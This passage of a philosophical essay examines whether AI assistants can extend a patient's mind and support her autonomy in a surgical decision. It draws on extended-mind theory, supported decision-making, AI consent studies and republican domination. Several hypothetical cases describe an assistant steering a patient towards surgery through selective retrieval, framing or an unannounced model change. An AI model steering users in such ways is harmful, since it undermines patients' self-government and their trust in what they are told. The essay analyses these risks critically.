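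The chatbot's recall depended on the size of the chunks. When the texts were cut into 7,931 paragraphs, it could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. When they were cut into 1,086 longer sections, it did not recognise that he had a cat, because the numbers representing a long section capture less of its detail. An assistant might similarly tell the patient that she has never coped well with a bad week, even though her note about doing so is still on file. Clark and Chalmers allow for some unreliable retrieval. They imagine a woman whose brain has only a poor connection to her memories, and they still credit her with beliefs, hesitating only if she had to struggle to retrieve things and often failed.

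It may also matter who starts the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, but in Smart and colleagues' system an app fetches the text and passes it to the language model. This is the main reason they doubt that the model itself has an extended memory, though they do not all agree on how much it matters. By this reasoning, the patient would be like Otto when she looks up an old note, but not when the assistant picks notes without being asked. Brains also bring up memories unasked, so this difference does not put the notes outside her mind. But if the assistant always picked notes about bad weeks, it could steer her towards surgery without her noticing.

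The condition of automatic trust creates a problem. The more carefully the patient checks what the assistant tells her, the less it resembles Otto's notebook and the weaker the case that it is part of her mind. But if she stops checking, she becomes easier to mislead. The New Scientist feature describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers memorised a list of words and typed them out as an aid. The researchers secretly added a word to the saved lists, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. People also trust their own memories without checking, and those can be wrong. But other people, including the company that runs the assistant, can edit its memory much more easily than hers.

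The condition of past acceptance distinguishes what the patient told the assistant from what it wrote itself. Her note "could not get out of bed for three days" meets the condition because she dictated it. If the assistant condensed a year of such notes into "tolerates her symptoms poorly", that summary meets it only if she has read it and agreed. A recommendation the assistant generates this morning cannot meet it, because she has never seen it. There is therefore a reasonable case for counting her notes as part of her mind, and a much weaker one for counting the assistant's advice.

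### Extenders, collaborators and substitutes

Advice might still be part of her thinking even if it is not one of her beliefs. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, offer an account that covers more than memory. They define a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and enables or improves her thinking, where removing it would cancel the whole benefit or more. (It would cancel more than the benefit if her own skill had withered in the meantime.) An AI extender is one that uses AI. They write A[E] for a person A extended by E, and contrast this with other ways of using the same technology. Translation shows the differences:

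| Notation | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A[E] | E extends A | A translator gives the software the easy sentences, keeps those it would get wrong, and corrects its output |
| A + E | A and E collaborate | A translator and an autonomous system work on a book as two contributors |
| A ← E | E replaces A | The software translates the whole novel in one go |
| Aᴱ | A has absorbed E | The translator has learnt the software's methods and no longer needs it |

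On this account, an extender must lack machine autonomy, because otherwise the person is collaborating with it. Systems were easier to classify this way in 2019 than they are now. The same assistant can find an old note for the patient, argue with her about what it means and then book an appointment without supervision, so it may be an extender, a collaborator and a substitute within an hour.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold also say that the parity principle cannot cover abilities that no brain has, because it compares an outside process with one that could happen in the head. They still accept that extenders can supply such abilities, and they point to other arguments for extended cognition. *Artificial intelligence and human enhancement* considers a more cautious reading, that AI enables people to behave as if their natural intelligence had improved. Removing the system would not show which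 reading is right, because the person's performance would drop under either one.

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, applies the idea to action. Noller thinks AI extends human agency, because it can carry out purposes but always receives them from autonomous human beings. On this view, it is a mistake to treat AI as either a mere tool or a separate agent. If this is right, the assistant has no will of its own, so the patient cannot share her decision with it.

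However, a purpose that comes from human beings may not come from the patient. Noller traces the purposes in an AI system partly to the people who wrote its training texts and partly to those who trained it. The assistant may therefore extend the agency of many people, and the patient is only one of them. Noller accepts that AI can restrict human agency if people use it improperly, and asks for systems that are transparent to the purposes we have set for ourselves. But this is a requirement for a good extension, and an assistant can extend someone's agency in Noller's sense without meeting it.

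### Does the argument let in too much?

The best-known objection to the extended mind is cognitive bloat. If a notebook entry can be a belief, perhaps everything a person can easily look up is one too. The patient can open an online encyclopedia within seconds and usually trusts it, but it would be absurd to say she already believes every article in it.

Clark and Chalmers expected a worry like this, and replied that the Internet would probably fail several of their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That reply was stronger in 1998, when few people fitted the description. Requiring that she accepted the information in the past would still exclude the encyclopedia, since she has never read most of it. But it would also exclude anything she had picked up without noticing, and it would make her beliefs depend on her history as well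 as on what guides her behaviour now. Clark and Chalmers accept a vague boundary, and say that in some cases there may be no fact about whether a person has the belief.

They also let in other people. A waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a customer's beliefs about the meals he likes, and in a very interdependent couple, one partner might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. Critics may see this as more bloat. If the patient's husband remembers her symptoms better than she does, and she relies on him completely, he might be part of how she remembers. But he would still be a separate person, who might, for instance, dread looking after her following an operation. Something that is part of a person's thinking can also be a second party with its own aims, so even if the assistant is part of the patient's mind, she may not be deciding alone.

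### Parts and causes

Many things affect thinking without being part of it, as when a cup of coffee helps the patient reason better. Defenders of embedded cognition similarly hold that our thinking depends heavily on notebooks and AI systems, but that these tools remain part of the environment. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that defenders of extended cognition think some of these tools are literally parts of the mind.

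The mutual manipulability test is an attempt to settle such cases by experiment. It treats thinking as a mechanism and says that a component is part of the mechanism if influence runs both ways:

1. Changing the component changes what the mechanism does.
2. Changing what the mechanism does changes the component.

A brain region involved in memory passes the test because damage to it impairs remembering, and giving someone a memory task changes the activity in the region. Coffee fails because drinking it changes how the patient thinks, but thinking harder does not change the coffee.

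*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short proposal from 2026, applies the test to people who use AI. An experimenter would first alter the system's memory or context and see whether the person reasons differently, then alter the person's goals or prompts and see whether the system's outputs and internal states change. The patient's assistant would surely pass both parts, but so would her doctor, whose explanations change her reasoning and whose answers change with her questions. Used this way, the test does not distinguish between being part of a person and being in conversation with her.

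The proposal therefore also requires the person and the system to be highly integrated on eight dimensions, which it takes from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. That could exclude a doctor she sees twice a year, but it would not clearly exclude the husband. Someone still has to decide how much integration is enough. The proposal describes how researchers could take these measurements but reports none.

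Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, doubt that an analysis of mechanisms can settle the question by itself, because we can often describe the same device either as a cause of someone's thinking or as part of it. They also cite philosophers who argue that the main open questions about autonomy, responsibility and manipulation are the same either way. This seems right for most purposes, since an assistant that misleads the patient does so whether or not it is part of her mind. The classification may matter more when someone tampers with the assistant. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, deleting the patient's notes could be a more serious wrong than damaging her property.

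### Storing and generating

Otto's notebook contains the words he wrote in it, whereas a language model composes new ones. Noller (2025) stresses in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* that a language model's outputs are not simply retrieved from stored data. If the patient asks the assistant what she has always cared about most, it may give her a well-phrased answer that she has never believed.

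A defender of the extended mind can reply that brains also produce new content. People reconstruct memories as they recall them, and they have thoughts that nobody stored in their minds. By the parity principle, novelty alone cannot rule out the assistant as part of a person's mind. This reply works for thinking in general, but it does not justify the comparison with Otto, whose notebook entries counted as beliefs partly because he had already accepted them.

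*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) gives a name to cases in which AI generates content in the middle of a person's creative process, such as drawing or writing. "Midtended" combines "intention" and "extended". The risks it discusses include loss of authenticity, alienation and an imbalance between how much the person and the system can generate. Suppose the patient begins to write "I am afraid that", the assistant suggests "I will become a burden to my family", and she accepts. The suggestion may have put into words a fear she already had, or it may have given her a new one. The sentence and the keystroke that accepted it are the same in both cases, so neither shows which happened. She might find out later by asking herself whether the fear fits what she felt before, but by then the suggestion may have changed how she remembers those feelings.

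### From extended thinking to extended autonomy

Even if all of these objections fail and the assistant really is part of the patient's mind, it does not follow that what it produces is her own, or that she governs herself when she acts on it. That would follow only if everything a person's own thinking produces belonged to her in the sense that matters for autonomy, which is false even when her brain does all the thinking.

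Someone with a compulsion to check the lock may go back to the door six times. The compulsion arises entirely in her own brain, yet, like the addict in Frankfurt's account, she does not govern herself when she gives in to it. If being in her brain does not make an impulse hers, the parity principle gives us no reason to think that being in her extended mind would. Clark and Chalmers say that an extended mind implies an extended self, and that the notebook is central to Otto's identity as a cognitive agent. But this self consists largely of his lasting beliefs, and it can include much that he would reject if he thought about it.

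Some of Clark and Chalmers's critics describe more external compulsions. Noller cites Jesper Aagaard on "digital akrasia", which is acting against one's better judgement when lured by a device. He also cites Jan Slaby on "mind invasion", in which technology and institutions reshape people's feelings and conduct, often against their earlier inclinations. Aagaard and Slaby both think that work on extended cognition has too readily portrayed people and their tools as being in harmony.

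Telakivi and colleagues distinguish being part of a person's cognition from being part of the person as an agent, and illustrate the difference with several invented users. Mari has a personality disorder so severe that she cannot choose freely when her emotions take over. A "smart" shirt improves her impulse control, so she can decide for herself. Reko, a busy father, gets an app that plans his day, drafts his messages and tells him which tasks to drop. After a while his choices come from the app and he no longer feels in charge. Sari buys a "moral enhancer" to relieve her of demanding decisions. She keeps doing the right thing for a time, but the prompts do not feel like her own, and she loses the motivation to follow them.

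In all three cases, a device has taken over part of someone's thinking. Telakivi and colleagues still find it natural to count Mari's shirt as part of the agent, but to describe Reko as an agent whom the technology suppresses. They defend this difference by starting from the capacities that make someone a moral agent, such as choosing freely and deliberating about reasons. They count a device as part of the agent if it helps make up those capacities, but not if it obstructs them.

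This fits how we treat compulsions, which we regard as obstacles to a person's agency even though they are in her head. But it reverses the order of explanation that the extended mind thesis seemed to offer. We have to know that the shirt helps Mari govern herself before we can call it part of her as an agent, so calling it a part cannot explain why its help supports her autonomy. The explanation has to come from the competence and authenticity conditions, which apply equally to help from outside.

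In *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, Mason Cash (2010) points out that proponents of extended cognition and feminist philosophers make parallel criticisms of individualism, the former about thinking and the latter about the self. On the resulting relational view, a person's surroundings may support or impair her autonomy, and she has no self-sufficient core from which she could govern herself without them. We would then judge the patient's assistant by how it affects her ability to lead her life, and where her mind stops would matter much less.

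Cash also makes the more radical claim that thinking and responsibility are fundamentally communal, and that individuals are only one of the places where they can be found. On this view bloat is less of a problem, because thinking isn't expected to stay inside one person, but self-government is harder to locate. If the reasons for the operation belong to some wider entity that includes the patient, it is no longer obvious that she should be the one to decide about her own body. One can accept that her surroundings shape and support her deliberation without accepting that thinking is fundamentally communal. *Autonomy and Relational Cognition* makes the more modest claim that evidence about how thinking depends on its environment favours accounts on which autonomy depends, as a matter of fact, on relations with others. That conclusion would stand even if the assistant were only a cause of the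 patient's thinking.

The relational view also raises a question of fairness. Cash's later paper, *Cognition Without Borders* (2013), ends with political and ethical concerns about the unequal distribution of cognitive resources. If people need such resources to govern themselves, a patient who can no longer pay for her assistant may lose part of her ability to decide. Hernández-Orallo and Vold conclude from the same thought that nobody should remove an extender because its user can no longer afford it.

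### Implants and avatars

A device is not part of a person just because it is inside their skull. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed people with epilepsy whose brain implants predicted their seizures. Some felt more in control, while others felt estranged from themselves.

Such reports are good evidence of what it is like to live with an implant. They also bear on the authenticity condition, because a person who experiences a device as alien may be refusing to identify with what it leads her to do. They are weaker evidence about whether the device is part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that whether something counts as a belief does not depend on how it feels to retrieve it, and someone can feel at one with a device that misleads her. Feeling estranged also does not prove that she has lost autonomy. Accurate warnings might upset a person's view of herself as healthy but allow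 her to plan her week. To learn whether she governs herself better, we would need to know what she now decides, for what reasons, and whether she endorses those decisions, as well as how she feels.

*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, a prototype virtual-reality system in which an avatar speaks for its user. The user answers a question aloud, and the system transcribes the answer. A language model then edits, extends or reformulates the text, and the avatar speaks the new version in a clone of the user's voice or in a neutral synthetic one. The user controls the avatar's arms but watches it from outside. Zhang and colleagues hope that people will experience the avatar's words as their own expression, and imagine uses such as helping people who struggle to speak clearly in public. The system currently takes about 11.6 seconds to produce its version, and they fear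 this delay could weaken the user's sense of agency.

They have not yet tested it on participants. In the experiment they plan, people will discuss moral dilemmas with a virtual character. After each answer, the avatar will continue on their behalf by repeating what they said, improving on it or arguing for the opposite conclusion, in either the cloned voice or a robotic one. Participants will then rate how much agency and authorship they felt.

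The reversed answers should be the most informative. If people felt that an argument against their own view was theirs because they heard it in their own voice, the feeling of authorship would be a poor guide to whose view it was. If they disowned it, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might still accept an improved answer that had changed what they meant. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes mistake text from a language model for their own. They suggest that future systems might need to record which words came from the user and which from the system. Such a record could show a user where a sentence came from, but she would still have to decide whether she agreed with it.

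## Can someone govern her own life when another does part of the thinking?

Long before language models existed, philosophers and lawyers had to ask how much thinking one person can do for another, because some people with intellectual disabilities cannot make certain decisions without help. Kristina Chew writes about her son Charlie, who is autistic and speaks very little. She knows that she may be wrong about what he experiences, and that he may never be able to correct her. She worries most that her own voice could easily replace his.

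McCarthy and Howard's *Supported Decision-Making* uses Charlie's situation to compare three ways of making medical decisions. Under independent control, the patient decides alone and asks for advice only if he wants it. That suits many people with intellectual disabilities, but everyone who deals with Charlie has to interpret him, so it is unclear how he could decide alone. Under substituted judgement, a helper (the "trustee") decides as the patient would if he had full information and could process it. If the patient once had that ability, the helper can draw on what he used to say. For Charlie, the helper has to imagine someone with quite different mental abilities, who might not want what Charlie wants, and can do so without asking Charlie. Under supported decision-making, the helper and the patient communicate to reach a single decision, which still comes from the patient.

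Courts have sometimes given patients less say than any of these. In 2007 a US appeals court held that decisions about surgery for people who had never had legal capacity should rest on their best interests, because nobody could ascertain their true wishes. The plaintiffs had expressed clear wishes about the surgery. International law was already moving the other way. The United Nations adopted its disability convention in 2006, and in 2014 the committee that monitors it interpreted Article 12 as prohibiting surrogate decision-making in favour of supported decision-making. Spain reformed its civil law in this direction in 2021, according to *Supported Decision‐Making Inventory*.

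Doing what a person wants is different from letting her decide. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Daniel Groll. Bob, whose capacity nobody doubts, refuses a feeding tube. His surgeon weighs the danger of going without it against the distress of having it forced on him, then tells him she has decided against the tube because he doesn't want it. Bob gets his way, but he can fairly object that the decision was not hers to make. She treated his will as "substantively decisive", meaning that it outweighed every other consideration. She should have treated it as "structurally decisive", like an order that ends other people's deliberations about what would be good for him.

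By this test, an AI system that books whichever treatment best fits a patient's preferences does not let her decide, however accurately it predicts them. The same is true of software that makes a substituted judgement by predicting what an unconscious patient would choose.

### The helper as a prosthesis

In 2009 Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued that a helper could do much of a person's thinking without taking over. Liberal societies accept that people have different ideas of a good life. Silvers and Francis argued that they should also accept different ways of forming those ideas, including ways that rely heavily on someone else. They compared the helper to a prosthetic leg, which does the work of a missing leg without replacing the runner. The helper may do part or all of a person's reasoning but must not substitute her own ideas for the person's. The person has to be the "sole inspiration"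 for the result, and the helper should keep her own personality out of it.

The comparison also limits what kind of help is acceptable. Silvers and Francis defended the rule that lets sprinters race on prosthetic feet but not on wheels, because wheels replace running with a different ability. A mental prosthesis should likewise simulate the thinking the person would have done herself.

An AI system in this role can have leanings, acquired from its training texts and from the company that tuned it, even though it has no stake in the outcome as a mother does. Barclay repeats other writers' criticism that a human helper, unlike a prosthetic limb, has a mind of her own, so when she reasons for someone else she may be unable to keep her own reasoning out, or even to tell the two apart. A language model could fail in the same way without having a mind, because a fluent sentence about what the patient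 wants doesn't show which part came from the patient.

Barclay also doubts that knowing what a person likes is enough to show what he would decide. Suppose a man who cannot speak loves food but often chokes on it, and his mother refuses a feeding tube on his behalf because he enjoys eating so much. Barclay loves food too, but would almost certainly reconsider if eating became life-threatening. The man's enjoyment therefore doesn't reveal whether he would refuse the tube, and the helper has to make part of that decision for him.

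Even a perfectly accurate prosthetic reasoner would raise a moral problem, because it would need access to nearly all of a person's inner life, and people normally control how much of that others can see. Barclay imagines Ken, who confidently tells doctors and colleagues what his partner wants. Ken is offensive partly because he assumes her mind is simple enough for him to know. It is also often unclear how a person with profound disabilities could authorise a helper to reason for her, whereas a runner chooses to put on her prosthetic blade.

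In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan argue that a helper's act counts as the act of the person she helps only if that person guides or endorses it. If someone moves a woman's arm in a way she enjoys, he is not helping her to move it unless she contributes to the movement, directs it or authorises it. They compare the mental prosthesis to a tailor. Even if a suit fits only one customer, and that customer pointed out where it was tight, the tailor made it. Similarly, being the "sole inspiration" for a decision is not enough to make it one's own.

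Wasserman and McMahan conclude that some people, who lack self-consciousness and cannot reason about what to do, cannot vote or decide through a surrogate at all. The surrogate can only protect their interests. It would be different if the person had once been able to leave instructions, because the surrogate would then be carrying out her will. (Some philosophers would even count those instructions as part of her extended mind.)

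The patient with bowel disease has all the abilities that these people lack, but her role could still be as limited as that of the tailor's customer. Suppose her AI assistant asks forty questions about her symptoms and fears and produces a plan that fits her answers exactly. If she simply accepts the plan, she has only supplied information, as the customer supplies measurements. But if she reads the assistant's summary, "you want to avoid fatigue", and corrects it by saying that she can live with being tired but not with cancelling on people, she is evaluating and amending the account of what she values. Wasserman and McMahan treat this as a more active role than the customer's.

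### Collaboration without domination

McCarthy and Howard agree with Silvers and Francis that the patient's outlook should have authority, but they reject the ideal of an invisible helper. Wheels are unfair in a sprint because it is a competition that tests one ability, but a medical decision is not a competition, so it isn't cheating to use an unfamiliar kind of help that leads to a decision that fits the patient better. Most people also deliberate with others, and they choose friends whose judgement and concern they value. A helper who suppressed her personality might suppress the qualities that made the patient trust her. McCarthy and Howard suggest that a better model than the running blade is an octopus's arm, which explores with some discretion while the animal's brain coordinates it.

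A helper with discretion could take over, so McCarthy and Howard add another safeguard, based on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination. In their version, a person is dominated when others could redirect or frustrate decisions that are rightly his without responding to his concerns, feelings and values. The helper may argue, suggest and influence, but she must not have the power to commit the patient to something that lacks the right connection to his "evaluative perspective". This is his stable way of seeing and caring about things, including attachments and aversions he has never examined. Having such a perspective requires less than forming Frankfurt's second-order volitions, and Charlie can have one.

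They propose five conditions:

1. The helper can publicly justify the decision in terms of the patient's own perspective.
2. The patient has had an opportunity to contest both the decision and the helper's authority to take part in it.
3. Nobody can interpret the patient as contesting.
4. The patient periodically gets an opportunity to affirm that the helper is the right one.
5. The patient can refuse a helper without giving reasons.

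The first three together define what it means for the patient to endorse a decision, and the other two ensure that he keeps the ability to endorse or reject one. The patient's perspective must be included from the start, so that it can rule out treatments doctors would otherwise recommend. Using it only to choose among options that others have already approved is not enough. Third parties such as a doctor, a patient advocate or a social worker are also essential. They form their own view of what the patient cares about and challenge the helper when her account does not match it.

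A critic might object that this is still substituted judgement, since the helper interprets the patient and reasons for him. McCarthy and Howard reply that the helper must find out what the patient actually thinks about this decision, must defend her interpretation to other people, and does not have sole authority to decide. They admit that the helper's own views may influence the result more than a prosthesis would, and that their approach gives disabled patients less independence than other patients have. They respond to this difference by questioning whether full independence is the right ideal for anyone.

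Their account is weakest where a patient does not object. Someone who has learned that objecting is useless may stay silent, and the conditions then depend on third parties to notice. Objections can also mislead. Barclay describes Rose, a woman of fifty with a cognitive disability, whose legs hurt because of lymphoma. She believed that people shot her in the legs whenever she left the house. After long efforts to explain her illness, her carers accepted her refusal of treatment, and she died. Treating Rose's will as final meant that nobody was supposed to weigh what would be good for her, although she almost certainly misunderstood what she was refusing. Barclay doesn't argue that her carers should have forced treatment on her, which might have caused intolerable distress. But protection from domination cannot replace the competence condition, and support cannot always make up for missing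 competence.

### Scaffolding a decision

Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, extend the case for help with decisions to patients whose competence nobody doubts. Under traditional medical ethics, doctors should give a patient unbiased information and then protect her from influence while she decides. Wilkinson and Levy think this can cut her off from the people who help her think. Couples, for example, divide up remembering birthdays and bills. People also believe they understand zippers and flush toilets until someone asks them to explain one, perhaps because they are used to relying on others who do.

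They argue that people depend on others for their values in much the same way. Someone may be sincerely committed to equality but have only a vague idea of what it requires, and she fills in the details by watching and talking to people who seem to share her values. If the patient values independence, that could favour the operation, which would probably end her weeks of needing care. It could also favour the drugs, because a lasting complication from the operation might leave her needing care for good. She knows without help that independence matters to her, but she may need to talk to someone to work out which treatment it favours. Scaffolding is support of this kind, which lets a person understand a choice and apply her values to it.

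Wilkinson and Levy go further than most relational accounts. They hold that other people can be part of what makes up a person's ability to reason, and that the boundary between the two is blurry at best. Their practical advice does not depend on this claim. They suggest that a doctor treating a woman with breast cancer might first outline the options. Before discussing which would suit her best, the doctor might ask whom she has talked to when making big decisions. The doctor should also ask what kind of help she wants: facts alone, help with working out her priorities, a recommendation, or even a decision. If she prefers to decide alone, the doctor may mention that most people rely on others, but should not insist. Wilkinson and Levy compare the doctor to a walking guide, who may carry much of the load or only point out a route that the walker then ignores.

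On the scaffolding account, the fact that a patient would have decided differently without an influence doesn't show that the influence was manipulative, because good help changes decisions too. Wilkinson and Levy accept that pressure can make people act on values that are not their own, but they also say that the same parents might help one patient to think and undermine another, and that doctors rarely know a patient well enough to tell. Their account explains why influence can be legitimate, but it doesn't give doctors a reliable way to recognise when it is. McCarthy and Howard's conditions partly fill this gap, because a third party can check whether a patient was able to contest the advice even if no one knows what she would have chosen alone.

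### AI in informed consent

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose using large language models as scaffolding, in four steps:

1. A doctor discusses the patient's goals and values with her and introduces the system.
2. The patient talks to the system whenever she likes, asks questions and works out what matters to her.
3. The system writes a report on her questions, her concerns and any gaps in her understanding.
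4. The doctor reads the report, talks to her about whatever remains unclear and confirms her consent.

Patients often hold back questions they think are trivial, and a system available at midnight might get them to ask. It could also help them explain their options to relatives. But Allen and colleagues recognise that the system could settle a patient's values for her while appearing to clarify them. Asking how many months of life she would give up for better health already suggests that she should trade one for the other, and at roughly what rate. She might also defer to the system because it seems objective, and the company behind it might favour profitable treatments.

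One proposal is to judge AI systems that help people make decisions by how people decide as well as by what they choose. Evaluators would check whether a patient's choice matches values she expressed earlier, whether it remains stable when she reconsiders, and whether she can explain it in her own terms. But if she first states her values after a week of conversation with the system, a close match could mean that the system shaped both the values and the choice.

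*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 376 people in Britain about Robin, a fictional patient who needs gallbladder surgery. Everyone read the same conversation, written by GPT-4, about the operation's risks and alternatives. The researchers randomly told each person that Robin had been talking to either the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app called Consent-GPT. The human conversations lasted ten minutes on the morning of the operation, while the app was available for two weeks beforehand. The table gives the proportion who agreed, strongly or somewhat, that the consent was valid and that they would have been satisfied with the process.

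| Who spoke to Robin | Consent was valid | Would be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| AI app | 87.6% | 59.5% |

Participants also rated whether Robin would be justified in suing if a known complication occurred. Their ratings depended far more on whether Robin had been warned about it than on who gave the warning. If the conversation had not mentioned the complication, the median rating was 81 out of 100 for the app, 75 for the surgeon and 71 for the junior doctor. If it had, the medians fell to 20, 10 and 10.

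Most participants accepted that a person can validly consent after talking to a machine, although many would not like it. We learn little about steering from their opinions, because Robin wanted the operation from the start and only needed information from the conversation. The app's advantage in time may also have raised its ratings, so the survey may understate how much people dislike the machine itself.

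In their review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) found that studies of consent with language models are still mainly simulations and analyses of documents, with little evidence from real patients. Older interactive tools have better support. In one systematic review, 11 of 13 improved patients' comprehension. Simplifying a text can remove information that patients need. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a language model made consent documents easier to read, but reviewers gave the descriptions of risk lower ratings. Koliou and colleagues conclude that AI can help explain approved information but cannot establish whether a patient has the capacity to decide, acts voluntarily or has given final authorisation.

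Mourão and Juliasse (2026) object to the scaffolding proposal more directly in *Accountability for large language models in health care*. A language model determines what seems relevant to the patient by choosing the order and emphasis of information, choices for which clinicians have traditionally been accountable. A confident and apparently complete explanation can strengthen this effect, because she may trust its tone and be unable to judge its accuracy. Her assistant might begin with the chance of ending her symptoms or with the chance of a lasting complication, and the two versions could lead her to different decisions even if both were accurate and complete.

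Allen, Levy and Wilkinson had anticipated part of this objection. They point out that every explanation has some order and that doctors have their own biases and commercial pressures. Researchers can examine how a model presents survival figures to thousands of patients, which is much harder to do with a surgeon. This is an advantage, but the patient sees only her own conversation, not the patterns an audit finds across many. Mourão and Juliasse therefore want hospitals to tell patients that AI is shaping the information and to decide in advance who will be responsible for harmful framing. The two positions are compatible, since an audit could find slanted framing and a named person could be required to correct it.

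### The five conditions and a company's assistant

Suppose the company that owns the patient's assistant replaces the underlying model overnight without telling her. The assistant keeps its name, its manner and her notes, but now tends to discuss surgery first and at greater length. She can still make her own decision, so she is in a stronger position than Charlie. But McCarthy and Howard suggest that non-domination may be the right aim for all patients, and their conditions are a useful test of the help she gets.

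The assistant can justify a recommendation from her perspective by quoting her notes about the bad weeks. But it could probably justify the opposite recommendation just as fluently by quoting her notes about her fear of surgery. She could ask it for both arguments and see which one she recognises. Someone who knows her independently of the notes, such as her husband or a nurse who has treated her for years, would be a better check. McCarthy and Howard would have third parties defer to a human helper when a disagreement about the patient cannot be resolved. That makes some sense when the helper has known the patient for a long time, but it would be a mistake to defer in the same way to software she started using last night.

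She can contest a recommendation at any hour and as often as she likes, which is more than most doctors can offer. Contesting the assistant's authority is harder. If she complains to the assistant that the company has changed it to favour surgery, it may apologise, but it cannot restore the old model or remove itself from the hospital's consent process. She needs someone at the hospital or the company with the power to do that. She also needs some way to find out about the change so that she can object to it.

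An assistant can only partly judge whether she shows signs of contesting. It can notice that she keeps returning to the same question, but a text-based system cannot see her hesitate or look at the door. She also cannot see a doctor's reactions. One participant in the Consent-GPT survey thought that a live doctor's body language might have prompted Robin to ask more questions. A clinician who meets her can fill this gap, but only if he does more than read the assistant's report. If the system that framed her options also summarises her doubts, he may miss whatever it left out. He should ask her to explain the choice herself, and he should be able to read the conversation.

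The overnight change makes the requirement of periodic reaffirmation much harder to meet. She may have affirmed in January that this was the right assistant for her, but by March she is dealing with a different model. An annual reminder would not be enough, since the company can change the model at any time. Mourão and Juliasse recommend that hospitals require vendors to notify them of every change and revalidate the system before using it on patients again. Revalidation would show that the new version was safe enough to use, but she would still need a chance to decide whether she wanted it. The recommendation also would not help a patient who bought the assistant herself, because the vendor's duty would be to the hospital.

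Refusing the assistant without giving reasons may be harder than it looks. She can close the app, but she may have years of notes in it and no good way to move them, and her hospital may offer no comparable help from a person. The assistant can accept her refusal politely, but its owner would have to let her export her records, and the hospital would have to provide an alternative.

So the assistant can offer reasons based on her perspective, invite objections, ask whether she wants to continue, and stop when she says no. But it cannot guarantee any of the five conditions by itself while someone else can rewrite it. A second AI system from another company could compare the assistant's recommendations with her notes and perhaps detect the new emphasis on surgery. She would still need people with the authority to act on what it found.

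### Can the assistant dominate her?

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's three-part definition of domination to advertising and social media algorithms. Under this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference includes hiding an option as well as removing it. The company fits this definition if it can make the assistant omit the operation, or bury it at the end of a list, whenever it likes and without consequences.

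Pettit and others in the republican tradition of political thought argue that a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone is still unfree, because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill. In the same way, the patient may have received excellent and impartial advice for years and still be dominated by a company that could change it at its discretion, even if it never has. Evidence that an assistant's advice has been good so far therefore bears on her competence but does not settle whether she is secure in governing herself.

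Whether the assistant itself dominates her depends on what kinds of things can dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only agents can, including organised groups. A company can qualify as a group agent because its members are organised to act on shared aims. Hamilton describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will. On their argument, government by algorithm could even reduce domination by removing officials' discretion. They add that an algorithm might transmit the will of its creators. On this view, the patient's complaint is against the company, which exercises power through the assistant.

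Other philosophers think that structures and systems can also dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of warehouse workers whose software sets their workload and cuts their paid hours, and who usually have no way to contest what it does. Looking for a person behind each of these decisions may seem artificial, but republicans reply that the software is a source of power and that the agents who use it are the ones who dominate. This seems right for the patient as long as one company controls her assistant. It is less convincing if every hospital comes to require patients to use an assistant, each from a different company, because no single company would then be responsible for her lack of alternatives. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that even on Pettit's account, some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate citizens because basic liberties increasingly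 depend on them.

However, the ability to influence someone is not enough for domination, or the patient's doctor and husband would dominate her too. The important difference is how far each party can act with impunity. A doctor who hid the operation from her would risk a complaint, a lawsuit and the loss of his licence. Domination comes in degrees, so exposing the company to similar risks, for instance through independent audits and a duty to announce changes, would make its power less dominating even if it could still rewrite the assistant.

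An assistant with a will of its own could itself dominate people, however kind it was. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) discusses the fear that a friendly superintelligent AI would treat people as we treat pets, and suggests that being dominated by it might not be so bad. People might well be happy under such a system, but if they could not contest its decisions or dismiss it, it would fail McCarthy and Howard's conditions, just as the kindly master does.

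A slant can also arise unintentionally. Suppose the new model favours surgery because of a quirk in its training data that nobody at the company has noticed. Republicans would not call the quirk domination, just as they would not say that bad weather dominates people, but they could still object to the company's freedom to leave it uncorrected. If the patient ran a fixed copy of the assistant on her own computer, the company could no longer change it and so would have no power over her decision. But the quirk would remain, and it could still lead her to choose an operation that, by her own values, she should have declined.

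## Can a person and an AI system decide together as partners, or form one agent?

A helper leaves the decision to the person who has to live with it, while a partner makes it with her, the way a couple chooses a house together. The patient's assistant may write "let's work this out together", and after a few weeks she may start saying "we" herself. Whether they are actually deciding together depends on what a joint decision between two people involves, and on how much of that an AI system can supply.

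### What makes an action joint

Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust their pace to avoid colliding, but they are not taking a walk together. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert and asks what is missing. His answer starts from the way one person plans. Someone who means to visit her sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, rules out a ticket to Paris for the same dates, and does not reopen the question unless she learns something new. Bratman thinks that two people share an intention when their individual plans are connected in the right way. If they intend to travel to Boston together, the connections are these:

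- Each intends that the two of them make the trip, as well as intending to go herself.
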